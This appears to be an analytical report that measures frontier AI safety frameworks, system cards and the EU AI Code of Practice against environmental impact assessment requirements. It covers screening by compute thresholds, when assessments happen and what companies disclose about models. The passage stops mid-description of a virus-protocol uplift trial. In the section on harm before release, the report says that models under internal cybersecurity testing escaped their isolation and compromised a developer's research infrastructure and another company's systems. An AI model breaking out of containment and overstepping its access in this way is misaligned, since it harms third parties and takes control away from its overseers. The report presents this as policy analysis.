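# Frontier AI safety frameworks measured against environmental impact assessment requirements

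## What an environmental impact assessment contains and which AI documents are set beside it

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the procedure for studying a project's likely significant effects, publishing the findings and consulting people about them before a public authority approves the project. The United States introduced it with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and the European Community followed with a directive in 1985. Most countries now have some version of it for dams, motorways, refineries and power stations.

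Companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, also write about the harm their products might do. They publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They also report on individual models as they release them. These documents developed separately from environmental law. Comparing them with the required contents of an EIA can show which parts of an established procedure they already include and which they lack.

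### The procedure, step by step

*The right to have your voice heard*, a public guide from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, describes environmental impact assessment (EIA) as a process of identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating environmental effects before anyone makes major decisions or commitments. An EIA does not determine the outcome, but it ensures that the likely harm is known while the plans can still change. The authority may still approve a damaging project, as long as it considers the information.

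The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011, amended in 2014) defines an EIA as a process that begins with a written report. The process continues with consultations, an examination by the competent authority (the public body that decides on the project), its reasoned conclusion, and a decision that incorporates that conclusion.

Before any of this there is screening, the decision whether a project needs an assessment at all. Some projects always do. Annex I of the directive lists them, often with a size attached: thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, for instance, or airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres. For the projects in Annex II, member states decide case by case or set thresholds, taking account of the project's size, the sensitivity of its location and the probability and reversibility of its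 effects. In a case-by-case examination the authority publishes its reasons whichever way it decides. (AI law has a rough counterpart in compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which duties apply.)

Scoping comes next and determines what the report must cover and in how much detail. Under the directive, the authority gives an opinion on this if the project developer asks for one, and member states may also make the opinion compulsory. UNECE recommends scoping early so that the main concerns emerge while alternatives are still being considered and mitigation is easier to build into the design.

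The project developer then submits the assessment report, which describes the project, its effects, the alternatives and the mitigation. Competent experts must prepare the report, and the authority needs access to enough expertise to examine it. Other public bodies and the public concerned must then have a chance to comment while all options are still open, with at least 30 days to comment on the report. If the authority grants consent, its decision contains the reasoned conclusion and any environmental conditions, and if it refuses, it gives its main reasons. Monitoring continues after consent, in proportion to the project and the significance of its effects.

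UNECE's guide illustrates this with an invented case. The country of Fantasia wants to build a hydroelectric barrage across the river Styx, a few kilometres downstream of its border with Arcadia. The barrage would raise the river by several metres on the Arcadian side, harming farmland and some antiquities. Fantasia considers a coal-fired power station, which it thinks worse for both countries, and rejects the option of doing nothing because its people will no longer put up with power cuts. The Arcadian farmers object before construction begins, so the design can still be changed. The experts working on the EIA propose a bypass channel that would carry some of the water round the barrage and limit the rise. Arcadia reluctantly accepts, Fantasia builds the barrage with the channel, and the two countries monitor the results together.

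### The two lists of contents

The Espoo Convention, in full the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, deals with projects whose effects may cross a border. States adopted it in 1991 at Espoo in Finland, and it entered into force in 1997. Much of it concerns how the state of origin, where the activity takes place, must notify and consult an affected state. Its Appendix II lists what the assessment report must contain as a minimum. In plain words, the nine items are:

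1. The proposed activity and its purpose.
2. Reasonable alternatives where appropriate, such as a different site or technology, and also the no-action alternative, the option of not carrying out the project.
3. The environment that the activity and its alternatives are likely to affect significantly.
4. The potential effects of the activity and its alternatives, with an estimate of their significance.
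5. Mitigation measures to keep the harm to a minimum.
6. The methods of prediction, the assumptions behind them and the data.
7. Gaps in knowledge and uncertainties that came up in compiling the information.
8. Where appropriate, an outline of monitoring and management programmes, and any plans for post-project analysis, which compares the activity as carried out with what the report predicted.
9. A non-technical summary, with maps or graphs as appropriate.

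Annex IV of the European Union's directive covers most of the same topics and is more explicit in several places. It requires a baseline that describes the present state of the environment and outlines how it would probably develop without the project. The outline matters because a river that is already deteriorating is a different starting point from a stable one. Annex IV also requires the report to consider cumulative effects, which arise when the project's effects add to those of other existing or approved projects. For example, a small discharge into a clean river has to be assessed differently from the same discharge into a river that already takes waste from ten factories.

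The report must describe, as a separate item, the significant harm that could result from the project's vulnerability to major accidents or disasters and, where appropriate, the measures to prevent such events and the preparations for responding to them. The description of the project's effects should include indirect, long-term and transboundary effects, both positive and negative. Mitigation must cover construction as well as operation, and the report must state how far each measure reduces the harm.

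Espoo's Appendix II is stricter than Annex IV on one point, because it lists not building as an option. Annex IV requires the reasonable alternatives "studied by the developer", with the main reasons for the choice and a comparison of their environmental effects, but it does not name the no-action alternative. A developer could meet it by comparing three sites for a plant and separately describing how the area would develop without the plant. The standard for assessing the AI documents therefore has to combine both lists.

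Neither was written with software in mind, and their references to soil, noise and landscape are mostly irrelevant here, but their structure carries over better. For an AI model, the "environment" is the people, institutions and technical systems that the model might harm. The first factor in the directive's list is already population and human health. The equivalent of a major accident might be the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who has them run the model.

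### The duty to assess in general international law

The Espoo Convention binds only the states that have joined it, and the directive binds only members of the European Union. Customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states, binds all states and also includes a duty to assess, though a much less detailed one.

The leading decision is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina had objected to Uruguay's authorisation of pulp mills on the river the two countries share. The Court held that general international law may now require an EIA where a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence, the standard of care international law requires of it.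 The assessment must come before the project, and monitoring must continue throughout the project's life where necessary.

Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill but argued that international law did not dictate what the assessment contained, and that it need not consider remote or purely speculative risks. The International Court of Justice agreed that general international law does not specify an assessment's scope or content. Each state determines these in its domestic legislation or in the authorisation process, taking into account the project's size and likely effects. Argentina therefore had little basis for challenging the assessment. It complained that Uruguay had not studied alternative sites, but the Court rejected the complaint, noting that the company had evaluated four locations. The Court also found that the instruments Argentina relied on did not require Uruguay to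 consult the affected population, though Uruguay had done so. Uruguay did, however, breach other procedural duties. According to the Court's press release, it failed to give the joint river commission required information about the mills before the initial environmental authorisation.

Five years later, in *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice decided two joined disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It found that Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River breached no environmental duty, but that Costa Rica had violated its obligation to carry out an EIA for a road along the same river. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court considered the dredging too limited to threaten significant transboundary harm, so no EIA was necessary, whereas the road did carry such a risk. Costa Rica had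 produced studies of the road's effects, including an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment", but these did not meet the obligation because they were done after the fact. The Court found this violation even though it found no breach of Costa Rica's substantive environmental obligations.

In July 2025 the Court restated the duty more broadly in its advisory opinion on climate change. It said the requirement of an EIA for industrial projects expresses "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". Whether a risk is significant depends on the combination of its probability and severity, and states must consider the cumulative effects of activities that look harmless individually. States must also actively pursue the scientific information they need to judge the risk. The Court again declined to specify what an EIA must contain. It said states may reasonably assess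 the risk from greenhouse gas emissions through general procedures that cover many kinds of activity, but particularly significant individual projects still need their own EIAs.

Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), argues that failing to assess a risk could by itself violate the duty to prevent harm, even without proof that harm occurred. The Court's earlier judgments had left that unclear. Caroline Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, reads the opinion as treating EIA both as a separate customary requirement and as one element of due diligence. She thinks the "general procedures" may include strategic assessments, which examine policies or whole classes of activity before any individual project is proposed.

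A text by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, underlies these rulings. Article 7 of the text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), requires a state to base any decision to authorise a hazardous activity on an assessment of the transboundary harm it could cause. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. Fourteen years after their adoption, the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on them. Even so, both sides cited them in Pulp Mills, and the Court's 2025 opinion draws on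 the Commission's commentary for the point that states with developed economies and institutions owe a higher degree of care.

None of these authorities concerns AI. The Court's cases were about a pulp mill, dredging, a road and greenhouse gases, and the directive's project lists do not mention training a model. None of these sources includes an example of a court or state applying the duty to assess to AI training, so the argument for applying it there is for now one by analogy.

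The analogy has some merit, because the Court has described the rule in general terms and expects assessments to cover a project's downstream effects. But the articles of 2001 cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. An engineered pathogen that crossed a border would meet that test, though a criminal's choices would come between the training run and the outbreak. A campaign of political manipulation probably would not. Foster quotes two of the Court's judges, who attribute later combustion to oil production because people produce fossil fuels in order to burn them. Companies do not train commercial models in order for people to misuse them. Even if the duty did apply, it would fall on states, which would have to impose it on companies through domestic law, and it would not specify what the report should contain. The detailed lists in Espoo and the directive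 are therefore the better yardstick, and the customary duty mainly supplies the principle that assessment comes first.

### The AI documents

Companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies.

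Most of them revolve around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Nine of the twelve had such thresholds. All twelve described safeguards on deployment, and eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. The three best-known frameworks share the idea and differ in the detail:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2 in METR's survey) pairs each threshold with a set of "Required Safeguards" meant to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
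- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while "Critical" calls for them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) uses "Critical Capability Levels", which the company derives by working out the main routes from a model to severe harm and then the least ability a model would need to follow them.

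Every policy in the survey provides for its own revision, so a statement about one holds only for the version it describes.

The legal status of frontier AI safety frameworks has changed since 2023. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The developer still writes the policy and chooses the thresholds, but it can no longer treat the document as only a statement of intent.

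A system card covers one model or a small family of models. The developer publishes it with the model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. Some companies also publish risk reports, which argue how much risk remains after the safeguards and why the company considers it tolerable. Both started as voluntary publications. Senate Bill 53 now requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The largest companies must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the law allows this material to appear in a system card. As with the frameworks, the main readers are the public.

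The central text in Europe is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary but spells out duties that are mandatory under the EU AI Act. A company that signs and follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act, while one that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. When the Code was released, Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

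The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code produce two documents under this chapter. In the Framework, the company explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks in general and defines the level of risk it will accept. In the Model Report, which covers a single model, it must justify in detail why it judged that model's systemic risks acceptable. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. They are to release the model only once every systemic risk they have identified is acceptable.

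The main reader of both documents is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. CSET notes that companies need to publish only summaries, and only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market and to the extent needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET still judged the chapter far more demanding than industry practice in mid-2025, when almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk.

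### Plans and projects

An assessment report covers one project, such as a barrage at a particular point on a river. A safety framework, like the Framework under the Code, is not tied to a particular model and resembles a standing plan, or a company's own rulebook for assessments it has yet to carry out. It would be unfair to mark such a document down for not describing a model that did not exist when the company wrote it. The system card, the risk report and the Model Report are the documents that resemble an assessment report, so items such as the project description or the estimate of effects belong in them.

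European environmental law also distinguishes between assessing plans and assessing projects. Directive 2001/42/EC requires strategic assessment for certain public plans and programmes, and a project that follows from such a plan may still need its own EIA. In 2025 the Court similarly accepted general procedures for emissions but insisted on separate assessments for particularly significant projects. A well-written safety framework therefore cannot make up for a thin system card. However, a system card may rely on thresholds and methods that the framework sets out, so a fair reading considers the two together.

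The resemblance is limited because a project developer works within EIA rules set by legislation and the competent authority, while an AI developer writes its own framework and then reports on its own model against it. Even under the Code, each company sets the level of risk it regards as acceptable. It must set that level in advance, which, as CSET notes, prevents it from relaxing the standard when a release date approaches.

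### How the comparison rates them

For each step of an EIA, the comparison covers whether the AI documents contain the required content, whether that content comes before the decision, and who receives it. Each of these gets one of three ratings.

| | Supplied | Partly supplied | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | The documents cover the item for the particular model, in enough detail for an outsider to follow the reasoning | They cover part of the item, or treat it only as general policy | They contain nothing of substance on it |
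| **Does it come before the decision?** | The content is ready while the AI developer can still change course on the decision it concerns | It precedes a later decision, such as release, but follows an earlier one it should have informed, such as the start of training | It appears only after the decisions it concerns |
| **Who receives it?** | A public authority and the public both receive the substance | Only one of them does, or both receive no more than a summary | It stays with the company and its contractors |

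The answers stay separate because they can differ. Costa Rica's studies of its road provided some content but came too late to satisfy the duty. A full and careful Model Report that went only to the AI Office would rate "supplied" for content but "partly supplied" for readership.

"Before the decision" is harder to apply to AI than to a dam, which has one obvious moment of consent, before construction. A developer makes several decisions about a model, including whether to train it, whether to let its own staff use it and whether to release it. A document completed before release may be far too late for the decision to train. The content rating records only that the material is present. A system card can be rated "supplied" even if one of its predictions later proves wrong, just as an assessment report can satisfy Appendix II and misjudge a dam's effect on the river.

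## Deciding which training runs need an assessment, and when

The European Union's directive uses a fixed list, Annex I, to decide the clearest cases in screening. The list covers thermal power stations of 300 megawatts or more and plants that can make more than 200 tonnes of paper and board a day. It also covers plants that make pulp from timber, whatever their size, and nearly all nuclear reactors.

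A smaller paper mill, such as one of 150 tonnes a day, falls into Annex II and may still need an assessment. If the member state examines it individually, the developer describes the mill, its location and its likely effects, and the authority normally has up to 90 days to decide. The criteria include accident risks, other projects nearby and whether the location already fails environmental standards. The authority must refer to these criteria in its published reasons, so a neighbour who disagrees with a decision not to require an assessment can dispute the reasoning.

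A project that would normally need an assessment moves to Annex II if its main purpose is to develop and test new methods and it will be used for no more than two years. An experimental refinery that meets these conditions still gets a screening, though a lighter one.

### The compute thresholds

AI law screens mainly by compute thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Prighter, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to TensorFeed, the bill's heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EIA lists contain no revenue test, so even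 a small firm needs an assessment to build a refinery.

The European figure dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, without reopening the law.

An invented model shows how the two thresholds work. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

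6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run uses six times the European compute threshold but only three fifths of the Californian one. The company would therefore have systemic-risk duties in the EU, while Senate Bill 53 would not treat the model as a frontier model. A model of the same size would need about 33 trillion training tokens to cross the Californian threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that compute combines model size and training data. A model half as large, trained on twice as many tokens, would therefore use the same amount of compute.

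The AI Act also has something like Annex II. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. But it does not have to examine every model that comes close. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the presumption, and nobody has to publish a reason for not designating it.

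### Compute as a measure of danger

The usual objection to these thresholds is that they measure an input, computation, which indicates little about what a model can do. Better algorithms and data produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A company can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer when it answers, neither of which adds to the training total. A small model trained on specialised biological data could fall far below both thresholds and still help someone make a weapon.

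The thresholds can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the European threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025) had earlier reported, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

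EIA has had the same weakness for decades. A gas-fired power station with a heat output of 310 megawatts on an industrial estate may well do less harm than a coal-fired one of 290 megawatts beside a wetland, yet only the first is certain to need an assessment. Legislators use heat output because anyone can find it in the plans before construction starts. Training computation has the same advantage, and few other facts about a model are available so early.

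That is a good argument for using compute as a first filter, but a weaker one for making it nearly the whole of screening. The coal-fired station still falls under Annex II, whereas the Commission's power to designate a model is discretionary and depends on evidence about capabilities that usually exists only after training. The compute threshold also goes out of date faster. Producing a megawatt of heat from coal has much the same effects from one year to the next, while the capabilities a company can get from 10²⁵ operations keep changing. The AI Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and how well the filter works depends on those updates.

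### Early notification, late assessment

European AI law comes close to EIA on the timing of screening itself. The trade site PPC Land reports that under the Commission's guidelines a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the threshold or the company expects it to. This duty can arise at the planning stage, because the company must reserve computing capacity for a large run in advance. The notification includes the estimated compute and how the company calculated it.

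The full assessment comes much later. The Espoo Convention requires an EIA before the decision "to authorise or undertake" an activity. No authority licenses training runs, so the relevant decision is the company's own decision to undertake one. By analogy, the assessment should be ready before the company makes that decision.

An EIA precedes construction even where most of the harm comes from operation, because building can do damage of its own and a project is much harder to abandon once the company has spent the money. A company might argue that training is only preparation and that release is the real project, since most of the harm would come from users, but both reasons apply to a large training run too. According to PPC Land, the Commission also considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, so training already falls within the regulated activity.

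*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides assessment into two levels. During development, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, which each company chooses and justifies in its Framework. A trigger might be a given amount of training computation, the end of a development stage, the first access by a new group of users or the addition of new tools. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, though a worrying result can lead to a wider assessment. In the full process, the company identifies each systemic risk, analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. This process is compulsory only before the model goes on the market and again when certain later changes occur.

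The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

Suppose the company with the invented model settles its plans on 1 January and notifies the Commission on 15 January. It must confirm its Framework by 12 February. Training starts in March, staff begin using the model in July, and the company releases it in October. By late February, the AI Office would know that a large run was coming and how the company assesses risk in general. But the Office might learn nothing about the risks of this model until it received the Model Report, which the company doesn't have to complete until the October release.

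Under one provision, signatories promise to proceed with development, as well as release, only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going on. This could stop a training run halfway. However, the company may base its judgement during training on the lighter tests alone, and it makes that judgement without a decision from an outside body.

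### What the companies test at each stage

METR lists the timing of tests among the elements that safety policies have in common. It gives examples of tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, but none before training. The policies differ in the details, and OpenAI's documents show how one company handles each stage.

OpenAI has begun to move towards assessment before training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from trial and reward. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but it is still writing the rules. The condition also applies to "continuing" a run, by which time the company already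 has a model.

One practical precedent dates from August 2026, when the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes a statement in which the company said it would first use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This is similar to a pilot study before a full project in environmental assessment. However, the company chose to delay the run and could set its own criteria for ending the delay.

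OpenAI's standing policy, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast requires safeguards during development only from the "Critical" threshold. It therefore responds to the capabilities a model turns out to have and cannot inform the decision to train that model. OpenAI was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

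The point at which a model needs an assessment is clearer for internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before employees use a model outside its isolated research environment, the company tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions. The company also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to behave. The review matters because at this stage the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

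OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, covers less of this. It serves as OpenAI's framework under Senate Bill 53 and as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. The risk assessments it describes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Review before internal use therefore depends largely on company policy.

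Testing is heaviest around release, when OpenAI runs further safety evaluations, has outsiders test its most capable models and publishes a system card. OpenAI's governance framework sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a new risk tier, except for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. The company thinks monitoring after deployment may address that risk better than evaluations beforehand, so an assessor has little to read about it before the release decision.

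### Harm before release

An assessment just before release can come too late, because models can do damage before customers have them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally for cybersecurity got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they compromised some of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that it could test the models fully. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞.

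If a rule ties the full assessment to release, a company that never places a model on the market never has to do one for that model. Only the lighter tests and the company's own controls then apply. The EIA directive is stricter with experimental plants, which must at least go through screening.

Internal use can also expose problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. Existing evaluations had not caught these failures, and the company suspended access while it developed new evaluations. This supports testing in stages, because some faults appear only in real work. However, employees and the company's systems were exposed to risk before the assessment was complete.

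Someone could also steal a model's weights before release, and an unreleased model can help build the next one. The dangers of internal development grow with capability, as OpenAI has said. An assessment at release therefore covers less of the danger as models become more capable.

### What a company can know before training

A model is hard to assess before training. An engineer can use drawings and flow records to calculate how far a barrage will raise a river. A company planning a training run knows the size of the model and the data, but it has no finished model to test. Skills in areas such as hacking or biology emerge during training without anyone designing them in, so the company has to discover them.

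Determining whether a model meets a capability threshold can take time, even when the model is available to test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. Studying the training plans alone could not have settled the question, because it was still open after OpenAI had begun testing the model.

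However, much of an assessment can be done before the model is finished. Samwald and colleagues list several steps that a company could largely complete beforehand: drawing up scenarios of harm, studying past incidents, interviewing experts, comparing models already on the market and defining the risk tiers. Only the evaluations, and the estimates that depend on them, have to wait. An EIA is also mostly prediction, and its report has to state the uncertainties. A company can't measure a capability before training, but that hardly justifies giving no estimate instead of a wide range.

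The Code already requires a kind of forecast. For each risk with defined tiers, a company must estimate in its Framework when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Each Model Report must also describe, in general terms, how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future and more advanced models may differ from its current ones.

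These forecasts could give the AI Office a warning before a dangerous run begins, but they are a poor substitute for a prediction about the run itself. An estimate that some model will reach the next cyber tier "between March and September" does not identify which training run will produce it, and it describes an ability rather than the harm that could follow. A wrong forecast also has no automatic consequence. If a model reaches the tier six months early, the company must still judge whether the risk is acceptable, but it does so after the model already exists.

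A company could make the forecasts more useful by attaching them to individual training runs. Before starting the invented model, for example, it might estimate a 30 per cent chance of reaching the next cyber tier, schedule tests at set points in the training, and have the safeguards for that tier ready in case the model reached it. The Code permits all of this but requires only the general dates. The company sends these dates to the AI Office with its Framework, and the public may never see them. The section on risk tiers in OpenAI's governance framework describes what a model at each tier could do but gives no dates. The document is a public summary, so the full version may include them.

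### Rating for screening and timing

| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Partly supplied | Compute thresholds identify the largest runs, but nobody has to publish reasons for leaving a model out |
| **Does it come before the decision?** | Partly supplied | Notification can precede training, while the full assessment has to precede only release |
| **Who receives it?** | Partly supplied | The Commission receives the notification and the full Framework; the public receives at most a summary |

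## Describing the model and the situation without it

Once a project needs an assessment, the report starts by describing it. Annex IV of the European Union's directive requires a description of the project's location and physical characteristics, including any demolition and the land needed during construction and operation. For the operating phase, the description must cover energy demand and the nature and quantity of the materials and natural resources used. The project developer must also estimate the type and quantity of emissions and waste. The Espoo list adds the purpose of the activity.

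The later steps of an environmental impact assessment depend on the quantities used to describe the project. For example, assessors can't predict a paper mill's effect on a river without knowing how much effluent it will release. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are the number of parameters, the training computation, the training data and the energy used.

### What companies disclose about a model

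Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are two versions of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company designed them for the hardest technical problems in areas such as coding and science. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. The announcement also gives the price and says the model produces output up to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor. Price and speed matter to an assessor because a cheaper, faster model is easier to use on a large scale, whether the use is beneficial or harmful.

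The account of how Anthropic built the model is much less detailed. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones. The previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Anthropic names its web crawler, states that it follows website owners' instructions, and mentions removing duplicates and filtering the data. The section has no figures for the model's size, computation or energy use. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, likewise listed the parameter count and architecture of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

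The Code calls for more. Its Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, where companies can record the information the AI Act requires. The table compares the form with Anthropic's public documents.

| Item in an EIA | Equivalent for a model | Anthropic's public documents | The Code's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended and prohibited uses | Described | Included |
| Design | Architecture and training method | Training in general terms | Included |
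| Size | Parameters and training computation | No figures | Included |
| Materials | Training data | Types of source, no quantities | Types, origin and amount |
| Energy | Electricity for training and use | No figures | Training energy, and computation needed for use |
| Emissions and waste | Carbon, water and heat from data centres | No figures | No separate entry |

However, few people see the completed form. Kennedys, a law firm, describes the chapter as requiring companies to share essential information with regulators, the public and "downstream" companies that build on the model. Each group gets a different part. The figures for training computation and energy go to the AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing what they record but does not require them to publish the form.

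Companies have some reason to keep these figures private, since a rival that knew a model's size and the amount of training data could learn a lot about how to build a similar one. EIA law also respects commercial confidentiality, so a chemical company need not publish every detail of its process. But total training energy reveals less than a full description of the method would, and energy use is a standard item in a refinery's EIA. Without that total, outsiders cannot assess the training run's own environmental effects.

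For the dangers that safety frameworks cover, the missing details about training data may matter more than the missing energy figures. A model trained on specialised virology papers raises different questions from one whose developers filtered those papers out, but "public and private datasets" would describe either model's training data.

The description also has to match the version of the model that the company tested. Anthropic's biology tests often use a "helpful-only" model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This is sensible for finding the most that a model could do, but the version tested is often an earlier snapshot from training. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

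The September card for Mythos 5.1 is less clear about which snapshot was tested. Its summary says that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot, but the methods pages say that several scores came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. The difference may be harmless, but in an EIA, a developer who changed a dam's height after the flood calculations would have to show that the calculations still applied.

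### The two halves of a baseline

Annex IV next requires a description of the baseline, meaning the current state of the environment and its likely development without the project. The likely development is easy to overlook, but a prediction of the project's effects is hard to interpret without it.

Suppose a river holds 1,000 adult salmon, and a study predicts that 700 will remain ten years after a dam opens. The dam's effect is the difference between 700 and the number the river would hold by then without the dam. That difference is 300 only if the stock would otherwise have stayed at 1,000. If pollution would have reduced it to 750 anyway, the dam accounts for a loss of only 50 fish. If a clean-up upstream would have raised it to 1,200, the dam accounts for a loss of 500, ten times as many, although the present stock and the prediction are the same.

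The directive requires project developers to outline natural changes only as far as they can with reasonable effort from the available information and scientific knowledge, so the outline can be rough as long as it is reasoned.

For an AI model, the present state includes how often people attempt a certain harm, how often they succeed, what tools they already have and how good the defences are. The likely development includes new models from other companies and any improvement in those defences. Most of these changes come from human decisions, so they are harder to forecast than natural changes such as a river's flow. As in an environmental impact assessment, the aim is to describe what would happen without the project, which here means if the company did not release the model.

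### Control groups in uplift trials

The closest thing to a baseline in AI documents is the control group in an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who do not. Anthropic described such a trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. The company asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Participants had 16 hours over three days. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point scheme with 18 critical points, where any single failure would make the whole procedure fail.

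Six participants had only the internet. Ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times without a human participant.

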